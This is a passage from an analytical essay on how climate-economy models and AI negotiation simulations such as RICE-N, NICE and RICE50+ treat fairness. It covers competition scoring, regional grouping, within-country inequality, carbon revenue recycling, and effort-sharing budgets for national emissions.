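|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 104.62 | 164.98 | 15.17 |
| Capital | 33,662 | 13,441 | 86,926 |
| Gross output | 6,704 | 5,364 | 8,665 |
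| Temperature rise | 4.51 °C | 4.55 °C | 2.37 °C |
| Economic index | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Climate index | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Training raised the agents' total reward by 58%. They learned to consume more and invest less, which lowered capital and output, and therefore the economic index. Someone who looked only at the indices would conclude that training had made the agents worse.

In the last run, a mask forced every region to invest and mitigate as much as the software allowed. A little consumption remained, apparently because of a minor bug. The reward fell to less than a tenth of what trained agents earned, but both indices were far higher. Multiplying the indices gives an area of 0.89 × 0.81 = 0.72. If the published scores are areas of this kind, this run would have placed second in the competition even though people in it consumed almost nothing.

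Output is a common proxy for living standards, and it works fairly well if savings rates are similar under every protocol. But RICE-N's agents choose how much to save, and a protocol can restrict that choice. Jiralerspong and Gidel therefore propose a utility index, either as a third score or as a replacement for the economic one.

### One hundred thousand runs, one hundred points

Renting and colleagues tested which of the agents' choices could affect the indices. In each run, they gave every region the same fixed values for five settings: a mitigation rate, a savings rate, a tariff, a desired level of imports and a limit on exports. Each setting had ten levels, and they ran all 100,000 combinations.

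In a plot of the two indices against each other, the 100,000 runs fell on exactly 100 points, one for each combination of savings and mitigation rates. Tariffs, imports and exports made practically no difference to either index. A team could therefore ignore trade in the first track, although trade was supposed to give regions leverage over each other.

The runs with the highest reward had a climate index of 0.33 and an economic index of about 0.6, both low. Renting and colleagues conclude that agents which learn well will end up near this point, so a team can only score better by exploiting the simulator. They add that regions have no reason to punish each other for saving too little, since a government may care how much its neighbours emit but hardly how much they invest. This is how they explain entering almost untrained protocols, and they note that the organisers had described the first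 track as purely a matter of optimising the metrics.

All regions mitigated at the same rate in each of the 100,000 plans, so the test can't show how the indices respond to different ways of sharing the burden. No plan, for example, had rich regions cutting 80% and poor ones 20%.

### Whose output counts

The economic index adds up output regardless of who produces or receives it, so it gives most weight to regions that already produce a lot. Marjou and colleagues list starting values for the 27 regions. With the production function used earlier, these values give a rich region of 166 million people an initial output of about 10.5 trillion dollars, and the poorest region, with 522 million people, about 0.36 trillion. A 1% loss in the rich region therefore lowers the index as much as a 29% loss in the poorest one.

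A utility index would improve on this. If it were the sum of the regions' rewards, an extra dollar would count for more in a poor region, as it does for a utilitarian planner. But a sum still can't show who lost. In the experiment by Marjou and colleagues, the default negotiation lowered the regions' combined reward by 8%. Sorting their regional results by starting output gives a more uneven picture:

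- The eleven regions that start below 4,500 dollars per person lost 17% of their reward on average.
- The seven that start above 25,000 dollars lost 5%.
- The largest loss, 27%, fell on a region that starts at about 2,400 dollars per person and has the most carbon-intensive economy of all.

Some of this gap comes from the reward formula rather than the negotiation. With alpha at 1.45, losing a tenth of consumption lowers the reward by about 6% in a region that consumes 1,000 dollars per person, but by only about 1% in one that consumes 30,000. So these figures don't prove that poor regions gave up a larger share of their consumption, but they give the organisers a good reason to check, which neither index would have done.

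### What a frontier leaves open

The organisers said they made no normative claims. Reporting a frontier fits this position because it shows the available trade-offs between climate and output and leaves policymakers to choose among them. In their announcement, Zheng, Bethke and Rose listed the meaning of "good" as an open question for experts in ethics, law and policy.

The frontier leaves open how much output to give up for a cooler planet. Renting and colleagues faced this choice with two versions of their club. The version that let regions defect balanced the two scores better, but they recommended the stricter one because they thought the simulator understated the harm from roughly one more degree of warming. They could make that judgement openly because both versions were on the frontier.

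The frontier shows policymakers trade-offs only between the values on its axes. As in JUSTICE, an agreement that helps the poorest regions but slightly reduces total output is left off the frontier, so policymakers never see it. The claim to make no normative judgement therefore holds for the trade-off between the two axes, but not for the decision to use total output as one of them.

Ranking teams by area goes further, because it replaces the policymaker's choice with a formula. For a team with a single protocol, the area is the product of the two indices, so it depends on where the zero of each index is set, just as the product of two regions' utilities depends on where their zeros are set. Suppose one protocol scores 0.9 on the economy and 0.5 on climate, and another scores 0.7 and 0.6. The first wins by 0.45 to 0.42. If the organisers had set the zero of the climate index 0.3 higher,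 so that a lower level of warming scored zero, the second would have won by 0.21 to 0.18.

A frontier with different axes can show the conflict that this one hides. Chen and Shi divide the regions of RICE into developed and developing groups and plot one group's welfare against the other's. Moving along their frontier shifts responsibility for mitigation between the two groups. Warming counts only through its effect on welfare, so someone who wants to protect the climate for other reasons would find the frontier incomplete.

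This problem affects global emission scenarios as well as learning agents. IIASA's *Envisioning just futures* notes that the scenarios' assumptions about who benefits and who pays are often only implicit.

### What the jury could add

The organisers did consider fairness. In their announcement, they listed economic disparities among the competition's possible unintended consequences, and they made ethics part of the second and third tracks. For the second track, Bengio and colleagues describe a panel of experts in law, policy, sociology, economics and environmental science. The panel considered each protocol's effectiveness, simplicity, feasibility and ethics, along with notions of climate justice.

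The jury gave first place to the Basic Club. Renting and colleagues had warned in their entry that the club would probably place a disproportionate financial burden on developing countries and regions that depend on fossil fuels. The jury may have given them credit for saying so and for proposing remedies. But the proceedings list only the teams' places, without separate marks for justice, so they do not show how much the warning counted. The summary of the winning entry covers its temperature results and its compliance with trade law but omits the finding about who would bear the financial burden.

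The runner-up, by Zhang, Pang and Qin, groups similar regions together and gives each region its own minimum mitigation rate, from 10% to 90%. Different rates help the poor only if they follow income or some other relevant standard, and neither index measures whether they do. If Zhang, Pang and Qin number the regions in the same order as Marjou and colleagues do, the poorest region must cut 90%, while a middle-income region of 705 million people has to cut only 10%.

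A jury can notice such things and weigh considerations that nobody has put into a formula. But it can't examine thousands of runs, and it judges only after the teams have chosen what to optimise. The jury seems to have seen this limit, since it called for AI-based recommendations to include normative values that could guide policymakers.

### Choosing a third axis

One way to follow that advice is to add a third index for distribution, but the designer then has to decide what it should measure. Suppose the world has three regions. North has 1 billion people who consume 50,000 dollars each, Middle has 3 billion who consume 10,000 each, and South has 1 billion who consume 2,000 each. Three agreements limit warming equally, and each costs the world 900 billion dollars a year, so they get identical scores on temperature and total output.

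| | Agreement A | Agreement B | Agreement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person, North / Middle / South | $549 / $110 / $22 | $300 / $200 / $0 | $840 / $0 / $60 |
| Cost as a share of consumption | 1.1% / 1.1% / 1.1% | 0.6% / 2.0% / 0% | 1.7% / 0% / 3.0% |
| Change in the poorest region's consumption | −$22 | **$0** | −$60 |
| Gap between the largest and smallest share | **0 points** | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |
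| Population-weighted Gini index of consumption | 0.468 | 0.471 | **0.466** |

Each agreement scores best on one measure. Comparing costs as a share of consumption or income favours A, which takes the same percentage from everybody. This measure is easy to explain, but it treats taking $22 from someone with $2,000 as equivalent to taking $549 from someone with $50,000. It would also give a perfect score if nobody mitigated, so it makes sense only alongside the climate index.

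Scoring outcomes by the change in the poorest region's consumption favours B. This score comes closest to maximin, and it includes climate damage as well as abatement costs if the designer compares consumption with and without the agreement. But it doesn't reflect that Middle, with three-fifths of the world's people, pays two-thirds of the bill.

The population-weighted Gini index favours C, because North pays nearly everything and Middle pays nothing. South loses the largest share of its consumption, but this has little effect on the index because South has only a fifth of the people. Weighting by population does avoid a problem with the Gini index of emissions in JUSTICE, which counts small and huge regions equally. The three values are very close together because climate agreements change consumption by a few percent, while incomes differ by a factor of 25. A Gini index of consumption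 may therefore miss differences that matter a great deal to the people affected.

The change in the poorest region's consumption is probably the most useful single measure to add when judging an agreement, because it relates directly to harm and is hard to improve by making everyone poorer. It still needs to be paired with a measure that covers the regions between the poorest and the richest. With the poorest region's consumption as a third axis, an agreement that lowers world output but helps that region would stay on the frontier, where policymakers could consider it.

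Teams would probably try to exploit a third index as they did the first two, so researchers should also publish the regional figures. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues already report the range of individual scores and mitigation shares alongside the total. Marjou and colleagues had to modify RICE-N's software to record results for each region, and they list fairness among the measures they could not easily add.

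## Who is represented when the world is divided into regions

A score based on the poorest region protects poor people only if their poverty shows in the figures for their whole region. If a modeller groups a poor country with a richer neighbour, the score may never reflect that country's poverty, and it will never reflect the poverty of people in a rich country. The choice of boundaries is therefore also a fairness assumption, because rewards, weights and bargaining rules apply only to the regions in the model.

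### Twelve, 27 or 57 regions

RICE has 12 regions. Five are single countries (the United States, China, India, Japan and Russia), and the others are groups of countries, including one for Africa.

Gazzotti and colleagues based the 57 regions of RICE50+ on the most detailed abatement cost data they had. They kept European Union and G20 countries separate and put most others into larger groups. Croatia, with about 4 million people, therefore has its own region, while one region covers nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa apart from South Africa. This difference arose because the data were better for richer countries, not because anyone decided that Croatians matter more.

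The 27 regions in RICE-N are fictitious. This is fine for studying bargaining in general, but it means no government can look up its own region and dispute the numbers.

The number of regions can also change a simulation's results. In the earlier example of random offers under RICE-N's Bilateral Negotiation, each of the 27 regions had a 93% chance of having to cut emissions by 90%. The chance would be 68% with 12 regions and over 99% with 57, simply because each region handles more offers when there are more regions.

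### An island with a large neighbour

Suppose an island state of 500,000 people shares a region with a country of 500 million, and everyone consumes 10,000 dollars a year. Warming destroys 3% of the large country's consumption and 30% of the island's. The region's average loss is 3.03%, compared with 3.00% without the island. The island's losses therefore barely affect the region's reward. The island also has no agent that could refuse a deal, whereas in the actual climate talks it would have its own delegation.

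Averaging can also cancel losses against gains. In RICE50+, the effect of climate change on a country's economy ranges from −50% to +50%, even when all regions cooperate. If a modeller merged a country that loses 10% with an equally large one that gains 10%, the merged region would have no net climate damage and no selfish reason to mitigate.

### Merging two countries

In a less extreme case, two countries have equal populations. Highland consumes 40,000 dollars per person and Delta 10,000, and both emit in proportion to their consumption. Mitigating at rate m costs each country m² × 1% of its consumption. If both stopped emitting, Highland would avoid damage worth 100 dollars per person and Delta 200. Smaller cuts would avoid proportionally less.

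Highland produces four-fifths of the emissions, so its own mitigation at rate m saves it 80m dollars per person and costs it 400m². Its best rate is 10%. Delta's own mitigation saves it 40m and costs it 100m², so its best rate is 20%. A merged region with one average consumer saves 150m and pays 250m², so it chooses 30%.

| How the model treats the two countries | Measured Gini index | Mitigation rate | Net gain per person, Highland / Delta |
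|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish regions | 0.30 | 10% / 20% | +$8 / +$20 |
| One region with an average consumer | 0 | 30% | −$6 / +$51 |
| One region that adds up both countries' logarithmic utility | 0.30 | 56% | −$70 / +$81 |

Merging the countries removes all measured inequality, although nobody's income changes. It also raises mitigation from 12% to 30% of their joint emissions, because the two countries no longer free-ride on each other. In effect, the modeller has assumed a deal that Highland would reject, since it does better alone.

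Using an average consumer also does not account for a dollar being worth four times as much in Delta as in Highland. A planner who counted each country's utility would choose 56%. But the bias can go the other way. If full mitigation saved Highland 280 dollars per person and Delta 20, the merged region would still choose 30%, while the planner would choose only 22.5%.

Lang acknowledges that RICE masks inequality within its 12 regions and suggests repeating the comparison of welfare weights at a finer resolution, for instance with RICE50+.

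### Why modellers keep regions coarse

One reason to use large regions is that simulating fewer agents takes less computing, which is partly why Biswas and colleagues trained only 12 in JUSTICE. Negotiation adds to the computing load. If every region sends an offer to every other, 12 regions send 132 offers per round, 27 send 702 and 57 send 3,192.

Modelling small regions also requires data that may not exist. A modeller who divides a continent into 50 countries may still have to give them all the same emissions trend, so the division adds less detail than it appears to.

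Coarse models are also easier to understand. Lang could trace the higher utilitarian carbon price to the damage estimate for Africa partly because there were only 12 regions to check. But coarseness is also a danger, because a single estimate for a whole continent had a large effect on the recommended world price.

### Rich and poor people within a region

Even a model with a region for every country would treat everybody in a country as equally well off. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) addressed this with NICE, the Nested Inequalities Climate-Economy model, which uses World Bank data to split each of RICE's 12 regions into five income groups of equal size. This raised the model's Gini index of world inequality from 0.55 to 0.65, because the regional averages had hidden the inequality within regions.

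They then varied who bears the damage within a region. Each group's share of the damage is proportional to

(income share)^ξ

where ξ (xi) is the income elasticity of damage. At ξ = 1, everyone loses the same percentage. At ξ = 0, everyone loses the same number of dollars, and at ξ = −1, the poor lose more dollars than the rich. Dennig and colleagues illustrate this with two people who earn 4,000 and 40,000 dollars and together lose 5% of their income, or 2,200 dollars. The row for 0.6 applies their formula to a value from later research.

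| ξ | Loss of the poorer person | Loss of the richer person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) |
| 0.6 | $440 (11%) | $1,760 (4.4%) |
| 0 | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) |
| −1 | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) |

The total damage is the same in every row, so a model that uses regional averages can't distinguish between them.

Dennig and colleagues kept Nordhaus's values for time preference (1.5%) and inequality aversion (2) but dropped Negishi weights. They required a single carbon price and ruled out transfers between regions. At ξ = 1, the optimal price was almost the same as without income groups. This makes sense because they also assumed that everyone in a region pays the same percentage of income for mitigation. A policy then changes every group's consumption by the same percentage, so splitting a region into income groups doesn't change the balance between its own costs and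 benefits.

At ξ = 0, the optimal carbon price was significantly higher. At ξ = −1, it was about as high as the price RICE gives under the Stern Review's assumptions, which include a time preference of only 0.1%. How damage is distributed within a region can therefore affect the optimal price as much as the disputed choice of discount rate.

Regional averages also hide what happens to the poorest people. At ξ = −1, the poorest fifth of Africans became richer over time under NICE's optimal policy but not under RICE's. Redistribution was a poor substitute for the extra mitigation in NICE's policy. At ξ = 0, every region would have needed a flat 65% tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, to bring the optimal carbon price down to RICE's level.

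But the comparison with Stern depends on an extreme value of ξ. Dennig and colleagues thought the true value was probably below 1, and negative only for certain types of damage. The later estimate of 0.6 suggests that the poor suffer disproportionately, but much less than at ξ = −1. The effect on the carbon price is probably also smaller.

Dennig and colleagues note that mitigation costs can instead lower the optimal carbon price. If poor people spend a larger share of their income on energy and get no refund, a carbon price hurts them more. *Unequal Climate Policy in an Unequal World*, a working paper by Belfiori, Carroll and Hur revised in February 2026, studies an economy in which spending patterns vary with income and the planner can't move money between households. It finds that inequality puts the best uniform carbon tax in that economy below the standard level. A follow-up study with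 NICE, *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes*, likewise concludes that splitting regions by income is not enough by itself to overturn the usual results. The effect of inequality depends on how both damage and mitigation costs are divided between rich and poor.

### Giving the carbon revenue back

The latest version of NICE has 179 countries, each split into ten income groups. Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues (2025) used it in *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy* to compare ways of limiting warming to 2 °C. They measured welfare by equivalent consumption, as in RICE50+, with inequality aversion set at 1.5.

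A uniform carbon tax did the most good when every person in the world received an equal share of the revenue. Another option was a loss-and-damage fund, which compensates low-income countries for climate damage. Every country would pay the same percentage of its carbon revenue into the fund and divide the rest equally among its own people.

| Use of the revenue | Largest increase in world welfare | Poorest half in low-income countries, 2030 | Poorest half in high-income countries, 2030 |
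|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment to everyone in the world | 15% | +$430 per person | Small loss |
| Loss-and-damage fund | 5% | +$190 per person | Gain |

The fund would need about 100 billion dollars in 2030, or 5% of the revenue, and 500 billion in 2050, or 15%. Equal payments worldwide would at times move as much as 2.25% of world output between countries. The fund's share of the revenue would stay small only for the first few decades. Later in the century it would use all of the revenue, because revenue falls with emissions while damage keeps growing.

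Most of the change in people's consumption in 2030 comes from taxes and payments, and a smaller part comes from avoided climate damage. The 15% therefore mainly measures the benefit of giving money to poor people. Someone who wants climate policy to deal only with climate change would not count that benefit. Young-Brun and colleagues say they measure overall inequality, not just the part caused by climate change or climate policy. They also assume that governments can distribute the money at negligible cost, which they admit may be difficult in the poorest countries.

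With no international transfers and each income group refunded exactly what it had paid in tax, different carbon prices for rich and poor countries did better than a uniform price. This agrees with Lang's result for RICE. When each country instead shared its revenue equally among its people, the uniform price did better until the middle of the century.

Grouping still matters in this model. The fund uses the World Bank's income categories, which place India above the cut-off for low-income countries, so India is among the largest contributors in total, along with China and the United States. If the fund also covered lower-middle-income countries, global carbon revenue would be insufficient within a few decades. Each recipient country divides its money equally, so a family that has lost its farm gets as much as one that has lost nothing.

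Young-Brun and colleagues left Somalia, Venezuela, New Caledonia, and Trinidad and Tobago out of their model because of data limitations. The model covers 179 countries, so it omits at least 14 of the 193 members of the United Nations. Its country-level detail is also uneven, since the emissions trends for all 179 countries come from projections for 12 large regions.

Even when an island state has its own entry, a model may leave out its main worry, sea-level rise. IAMC's *Snapshot of NICE*, a reference card from March 2026, lists temperature as the model's only climate indicator and leaves the box for sea-level rise unticked. The card also shows that NICE groups people only by income, not by age, gender or whether they live in a city or the countryside.

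### People without an agent

In RICE-N, one agent acts for everyone who will live in its region during the simulated century. Future people have no separate agent that could reject a plan, and their interests count only through later rewards, which the training discounts. The planner models also discount future people's welfare. At Nordhaus's time preference of 1.5% a year, a person's welfare a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as the same welfare today.

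Economists can represent generations separately. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes work by Kotlikoff and colleagues, who replaced DICE's single, infinitely lived planner with overlapping generations. With suitable redistribution between generations, a carbon tax could make all current and future people better off. The same was true in a later version with several regions when transfers depended on both region and generation. These models show that a deal between generations is possible, but future people can't negotiate one, so today's governments would have to make it for them.

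Heitzig and colleagues point out that RICE-N also leaves out domestic groups that can block an agreement, such as powerful lobbies and factions in parliament. They propose adding sub-agents for these groups and for other stakeholders that are not parties to the talks. If a region agreed to a mitigation rate of 12%, for example, the other agents could estimate whether its domestic politics would let it comply. If compliance looked unlikely, they could offer help or adjust the region's obligations.

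Giving groups within a region their own agents would make the simulation more realistic but not necessarily fairer. The designer would have to decide which groups get an agent, what each group wants and whether it can block a deal. Giving a coal lobby a veto while leaving out farmers threatened by drought, for example, would add to the lobby's power.

Heitzig and colleagues also suggest a mediator that proposes agreements and checks whether regions report their data truthfully. The mediator would need its own reward or training data, and they acknowledge that how to keep it neutral is unclear. They had not tested any of these ideas in RICE-N.

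### Who can check and change the models

People outside a modelling team can challenge its assumptions only if they can get the model and run it. Gazzotti and colleagues credit DICE's open code for the many studies that tested how sensitive its results were to its assumptions. Dennig and colleagues built NICE from a RICE spreadsheet on Nordhaus's website. Access to RICE-N's code let critics discover that tariffs in the model did not hurt their targets.

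Public code alone may not be enough for outsiders to use a model. NICE's code is public, but its reference card describes the documentation as limited. The card lists nine institutions behind the model, all in France, Germany or the United States, which would not receive money from the loss-and-damage fund. The economist Adrien Fabre, who thanks Young-Brun and her co-authors for sharing NICE and advising him on his study of international carbon trading, works at one of the nine, CIRED in France, so his experience is little evidence of what access people elsewhere have.

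Learning agents probably make a model harder for outsiders to check. Someone who doubts a number in a spreadsheet can change it and see the result, but changing a reward or a region in JUSTICE requires retraining the agents. A ministry in a small country may not have the computers or staff to do that.

There also seems to be little or no published research on what happens when climate negotiators use these simulations. The jury in the RICE-N competition included experts in law and policy, but they judged finished protocols. A more useful test would be to give delegates from an island state, a large emitter and a low-income country the same model and let each change the regions, the damage estimates and the rewards. Researchers could then see which results depend on who set up the model.

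## Comparing simulated outcomes with independent standards of a fair share

Researchers can also judge a simulated agreement by a standard from outside the model. The obvious candidates are effort-sharing principles, the rules for dividing the burden that scholars draw from treaties and moral philosophy. These principles cover who emitted what in the past, which the rewards in RICE-N and JUSTICE leave out. But turning a principle into a number requires further value choices, and for some countries these choices decide the result.

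### From a principle to a budget

A national emissions budget is the amount a country may still emit while the world stays within a temperature limit. Each of the main principles leads to a different way of calculating it:

- **Equality per person.** Everyone has the same right to emit, so a region's budget is the remaining world total times its share of the population.
- **Responsibility for past emissions.** Add the world's past emissions to the remaining total, divide the sum by population, and subtract what each region has already emitted.
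- **Capability.** Richer regions get less. One version divides the remaining total in proportion to population divided by income per person.
- **Need.** Set aside the emissions that poor people require for a decent life, then divide the rest.

Suppose North and South each have a billion people, average income is $50,000 in North and $5,000 in South, and the world can still emit 200 billion tonnes. North has emitted 350 billion tonnes since 1850, including 120 billion since 1990. South has emitted 50 billion since 1850, including 40 billion since 1990.

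| Rule | North's budget (billion tonnes) | South's budget (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Equality per person | 100 | 100 |
| Responsibility since 1850 | −50 | 250 |
| Responsibility since 1990 | 60 | 140 |
| Capability | 18 | 182 |
| Need, with 60 set aside for South | 70 | 130 |

Under the 1850 rule, the two regions' past and future emissions add up to 600 billion tonnes, so each is entitled to 300. North has already emitted 350, so its remaining budget is negative and it would have to remove carbon from the air or pay for cuts elsewhere.

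A fair-share budget measures what a region owes, not what it should do at home, because regions can still pay each other for cuts.

### What a consumption reward can express

If North and South swapped histories, so that South had emitted the 350 billion tonnes, but today's temperature, capital, population and technology stayed the same, their budgets under the 1850 rule would swap too. The agents' best choices would not change. A consumption reward depends on the past only through its effect on present conditions, so each choice would give each agent the same reward as before.

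A standard reward gives no weight to historical responsibility. It may even favour the region that emitted most, if its past emissions helped it build up capital that would leave it better off if the talks failed. The warming from those emissions, however, harms both regions.

The other principles fare somewhat better, at least with a planner:

| Principle | Each region maximises its own consumption | Utilitarian planner without transfers |
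|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Absent | Absent |
| Capability | Absent | Largely present, since carbon prices rise with consumption |
| Equality per person | Equal weight for residents of the same region | Equal weight for everyone's welfare, but no equal right to emit |
| Need | A region protects only its own people | Partly present, since a dollar counts most for the poorest |

Equality is the easiest of these standards to misread, because giving equal weight to each person's welfare doesn't require equal emissions per person. A utilitarian planner will let a region emit far more per person than others if its emissions are expensive to cut.

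A designer who wants responsibility to matter can give each region a carbon account. The account starts with the region's budget and falls by a tonne for every tonne the region emits. Regions that overdraw pay a fixed price per tonne to regions with a surplus, which lowers the payers' consumption and raises the recipients'. At 50 dollars a tonne, North would begin the simulation 2.5 trillion dollars in debt under the 1850 rule. A planner model could instead use welfare weights that reflect a right to an undamaged climate, in line with the argument by Lang, Kotchen and Gordon. Both methods require the designer to choose a fairness principle first.

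### Budgets for real countries

Li, Pelz and colleagues, in *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions* (2025), calculated budgets for 195 countries in four steps:

1. They took the warming limit and corrected it for aerosols, the airborne particles that hide some of the warming from greenhouse gases. This gave the total warming that greenhouse gases may cause between 1850 and 2050.
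2. They divided this total equally among the people expected to be alive in 2050.
3. In some versions, they gave less to countries with a greater ability to pay or larger past sales of fossil fuels.
4. They subtracted the warming that each country had caused by 2021 and converted the rest into tonnes.

In the central case, which skips the third step and aims for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, 86 countries had used up their budgets by 2021. They included 59 of the 68 countries that the United Nations classes as having very high human development, among them the United States, Britain, Russia, Japan and Qatar. Britain, France, Germany, Australia and the United States were some of the first to run out. South Korea still had 52% of its budget in 1990 but had used it up by 2006. China ran out in 2021, when Brazil had 8% left and India had 77%.

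Even the deepest domestic cuts in the models Li and colleagues examined would not bring the United States, Canada, Russia or the European Union back within their budgets. India's remaining budget is about ten times what it would emit if it made such cuts. So a simulation without transfers can hardly produce a fair outcome by this standard, however well its agents negotiate.

### How much the value choices matter

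Li and colleagues also changed their assumptions one at a time. The year from which they counted past emissions mattered most, followed by the combination of principles and the indicators used to represent them. Technical settings, such as the estimate of aerosol cooling, generally mattered less.

The case for starting in 1990 is that people are less to blame for harm they didn't know about, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change appeared that year. Starting then reduces both the debts of countries that have exceeded their budgets and the remaining budgets of those that haven't. In the example, it turns North's debt of 50 billion tonnes into an allowance of 60 billion.

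People who agree on a principle can still disagree about how to measure it. Li and colleagues measured ability to pay by income per person in one version and by the interest rate on ten-year government bonds in another. They reasoned that a government that can borrow cheaply can invest more. China, India and Indonesia got smaller budgets with bond yields than with income per person, while Russia, Iran and Brazil got larger ones. It seems odd to give Russia a larger budget because lenders distrust its prospects, but income per person doesn't measure whether a government can raise the money.

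Analysts also choose how strongly an indicator can adjust a country's initial share. Li and colleagues normally let it raise or lower the share by at most half. In the example, this limit would give North at least 50 billion of the remaining 200 billion tonnes, compared with 18 billion under the simple capability rule.

The finding that value choices outweigh technical ones needs qualifying. Li and colleagues count the warming limit as a methodological factor, although choosing between 1.5 and 2 °C is also a value judgement. This supposedly minor factor can also change the result for countries whose budgets are near zero. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 °C turns the negative budgets of China, South Africa and Iran positive, but it hardly changes the position of the countries that have exceeded their budgets the most.

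Li and colleagues mention criticism of composite measures that combine contradictory ideas, such as guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum while also preserving existing shares of emissions. Even if an average of the two looks balanced, someone still has to choose which principles to include and justify each one.

### Starting from today's emissions

Some value choices are hard to spot because they look like common sense. Most fair-share studies start a country's emissions path at its current level, since no country can halve its emissions overnight. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, show that this assumption rewards countries that have done little to cut emissions. It introduces a form of grandfathering, which gives larger emissions allowances to countries that already emit more.

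Suppose North emits 3 billion tonnes a year and its fair level is 1 billion. If a 2020 study gives it 20 years to reach that level in equal yearly cuts, its allowance for 2030 is 2 billion tonnes. If North's emissions stay at 3 billion and researchers repeat the calculation in 2025 with a new 20-year transition, its allowance for 2030 rises to 2.5 billion. A pledge to emit 2.5 billion tonnes in 2030 then looks fair, although it exceeds the allowance calculated in 2020.

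Robiou du Pont and colleagues instead start each country at its fair emissions level immediately, and a country that emits more can cover the difference by paying for cuts abroad. The United States, Canada and Australia then have negative allowances before 2035 under both of the researchers' methods, one of which is the capability rule with a further adjustment for past emissions. The researchers also ranked G20 countries by how far their 2030 pledges fell short. Adding a 20-year transition improved the rankings of Canada and Australia by nine places each, and of the United States and South Korea by eight each.

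Some grandfathering can be defended because high emitters are more likely to accept a deal that starts from their current emissions, and because sudden domestic cuts are expensive. Robiou du Pont and colleagues respond that the cost argument no longer applies once countries can trade their allowances. This depends on trade working well, and they admit that it will take scrutiny to ensure the money pays for additional cuts.

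Other assumptions lead to sharp disagreements over particular countries. One calculator measures effort against each country's projected emissions without climate policy. Robiou du Pont and colleagues report that in 2017 it rated China's pledge as nearly compatible with 1.5 °C, while most other assessments did not. Its results also imply that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have a right to international support despite their high incomes.

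A planner's cost-minimising path can't replace a fair-share standard because, as Robiou du Pont and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify who should pay for the emissions cuts.

### What people accept when they bargain

People respond to the history that a consumption reward leaves out. Banuri, Nguyen and Sergenti (2025) tested this in *Climate Change Negotiations Under the Shadow of History* with 212 students at the University of East Anglia. They randomly assigned players to be rich, with 1,000 tokens, or poor, with 250. All players earned their tokens by decoding words, and the rich had to decode twice as many as the poor.

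The players could then decode more words for a bonus, at two tokens a word for the rich and one for the poor. They didn't know that this stood for emissions. Afterwards, they met in groups of two rich and two poor players. If a group had earned more in bonuses than the session's average, it faced a 90% chance of a disaster that would cost each member 200 tokens. The players had two minutes to chat about how much each should pay into a fund that lowered the risk. They did this for ten rounds, in new groups each time.

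Banuri and colleagues told only some of the players that the earlier bonus work had triggered the disaster.

| Average per player, in tokens | History hidden | History revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of poor players | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| Contribution of rich players | 96.1 | 122.2 |
| Contribution of all players | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| Expected earnings of poor players | 113 | 129 |
| Expected earnings of rich players | 817 | 795 |

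Knowing the history shifted about a quarter of the poor players' contributions onto the rich players. The overall average rose slightly, but this could easily be due to chance. The chat also became less friendly, and "type", the experiment's word for rich or poor, became its most common word.

The evidence is weaker for the rich players' increase than for the poor players' decrease. When Banuri and colleagues account for the same people making several decisions, the decrease is significant at the 5% level and the increase only at the 10% level. The players were also students playing for modest sums, and they didn't have to answer to voters.

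Even so, a reward-maximising agent would behave very differently. According to the paper's figures, the first 50 tokens in the fund lower the risk from 90% to 80%. This saves each of the four players 20 tokens on average, or 80 for the group, but a player who pays all 50 alone loses 30. Later contributions reduce the risk by no more per token. An agent that maximised its own expected tokens would therefore pay nothing, whether or not it knew the history. It would have reason to react to the history only if the other players' behaviour depended on it.

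Making the agents averse to inequality, as Rogna and Vogt did in RICE, probably wouldn't reproduce the result either. The starting endowments were just as unequal when the history was hidden, but the players then didn't know how the problem had arisen. An agent can respond to that knowledge only if its reward or training gives the past some importance.

Revealing responsibility can weaken cooperation. Banuri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kline, Seltzer and colleagues (2018), in which six players first harvested a common resource and then had to prevent a disaster. Three "early developers" could harvest for ten rounds, while three "late developers" could only watch for the first five. The early developers held back somewhat, taking 65% of what they could in the first five rounds, compared with 78% in a version where everyone started together. The late developers took 85%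 of their allowance.

These groups had more trouble preventing the disaster than groups in a comparison experiment designed to separate the effects of inequality and responsibility. Late developers said afterwards that they had contributed less because the set-up was unfair. Unlike players in the later study, these players couldn't talk to each other, and they knew while harvesting that harvesting would make the disaster harder to prevent. Either difference might explain why cooperation suffered here but not in the later study.

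Even if people agreed that history matters, they could still disagree about how much it should count. In *Fare shares or nobody cares?*, Losi, Bosetti and colleagues asked 10,852 people in Britain, Italy, Norway, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia to rate the fairness of six principles for sharing the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Respondents fell into three groups that were stable across the countries. Two groups had clear views about fairness, and the third was much less certain.

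If the same three groups appear in both rich and poor countries, people disagree about fairness within countries as well as between them. In a simulation with one agent per region, an agent with a single idea of fairness would then misrepresent many of the people in its region. But people may judge the cost of carbon removal, a fairly unfamiliar technology, differently from the cost of cutting emissions.

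### What courts have decided

International law is now clearer about whether past emissions matter, but not about how to count them. On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate duties. According to the American Society of International Law, the court found that parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence in line with their common but differentiated responsibilities. *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (Le Moli, 2026) reports that the United Nations General Assembly welcomed the opinion on 20 May 2026 and called on all states to comply with it.

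According to Tonmoy Halder's *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the International Court of Justice held that science can determine each state's total contribution to emissions, both historical and current. The court also accepted that a state may have acted unlawfully if it missed an earlier commitment, such as an expired Kyoto Protocol target. But it didn't work out a method for dividing responsibility among many states, which Halder calls the hardest part.

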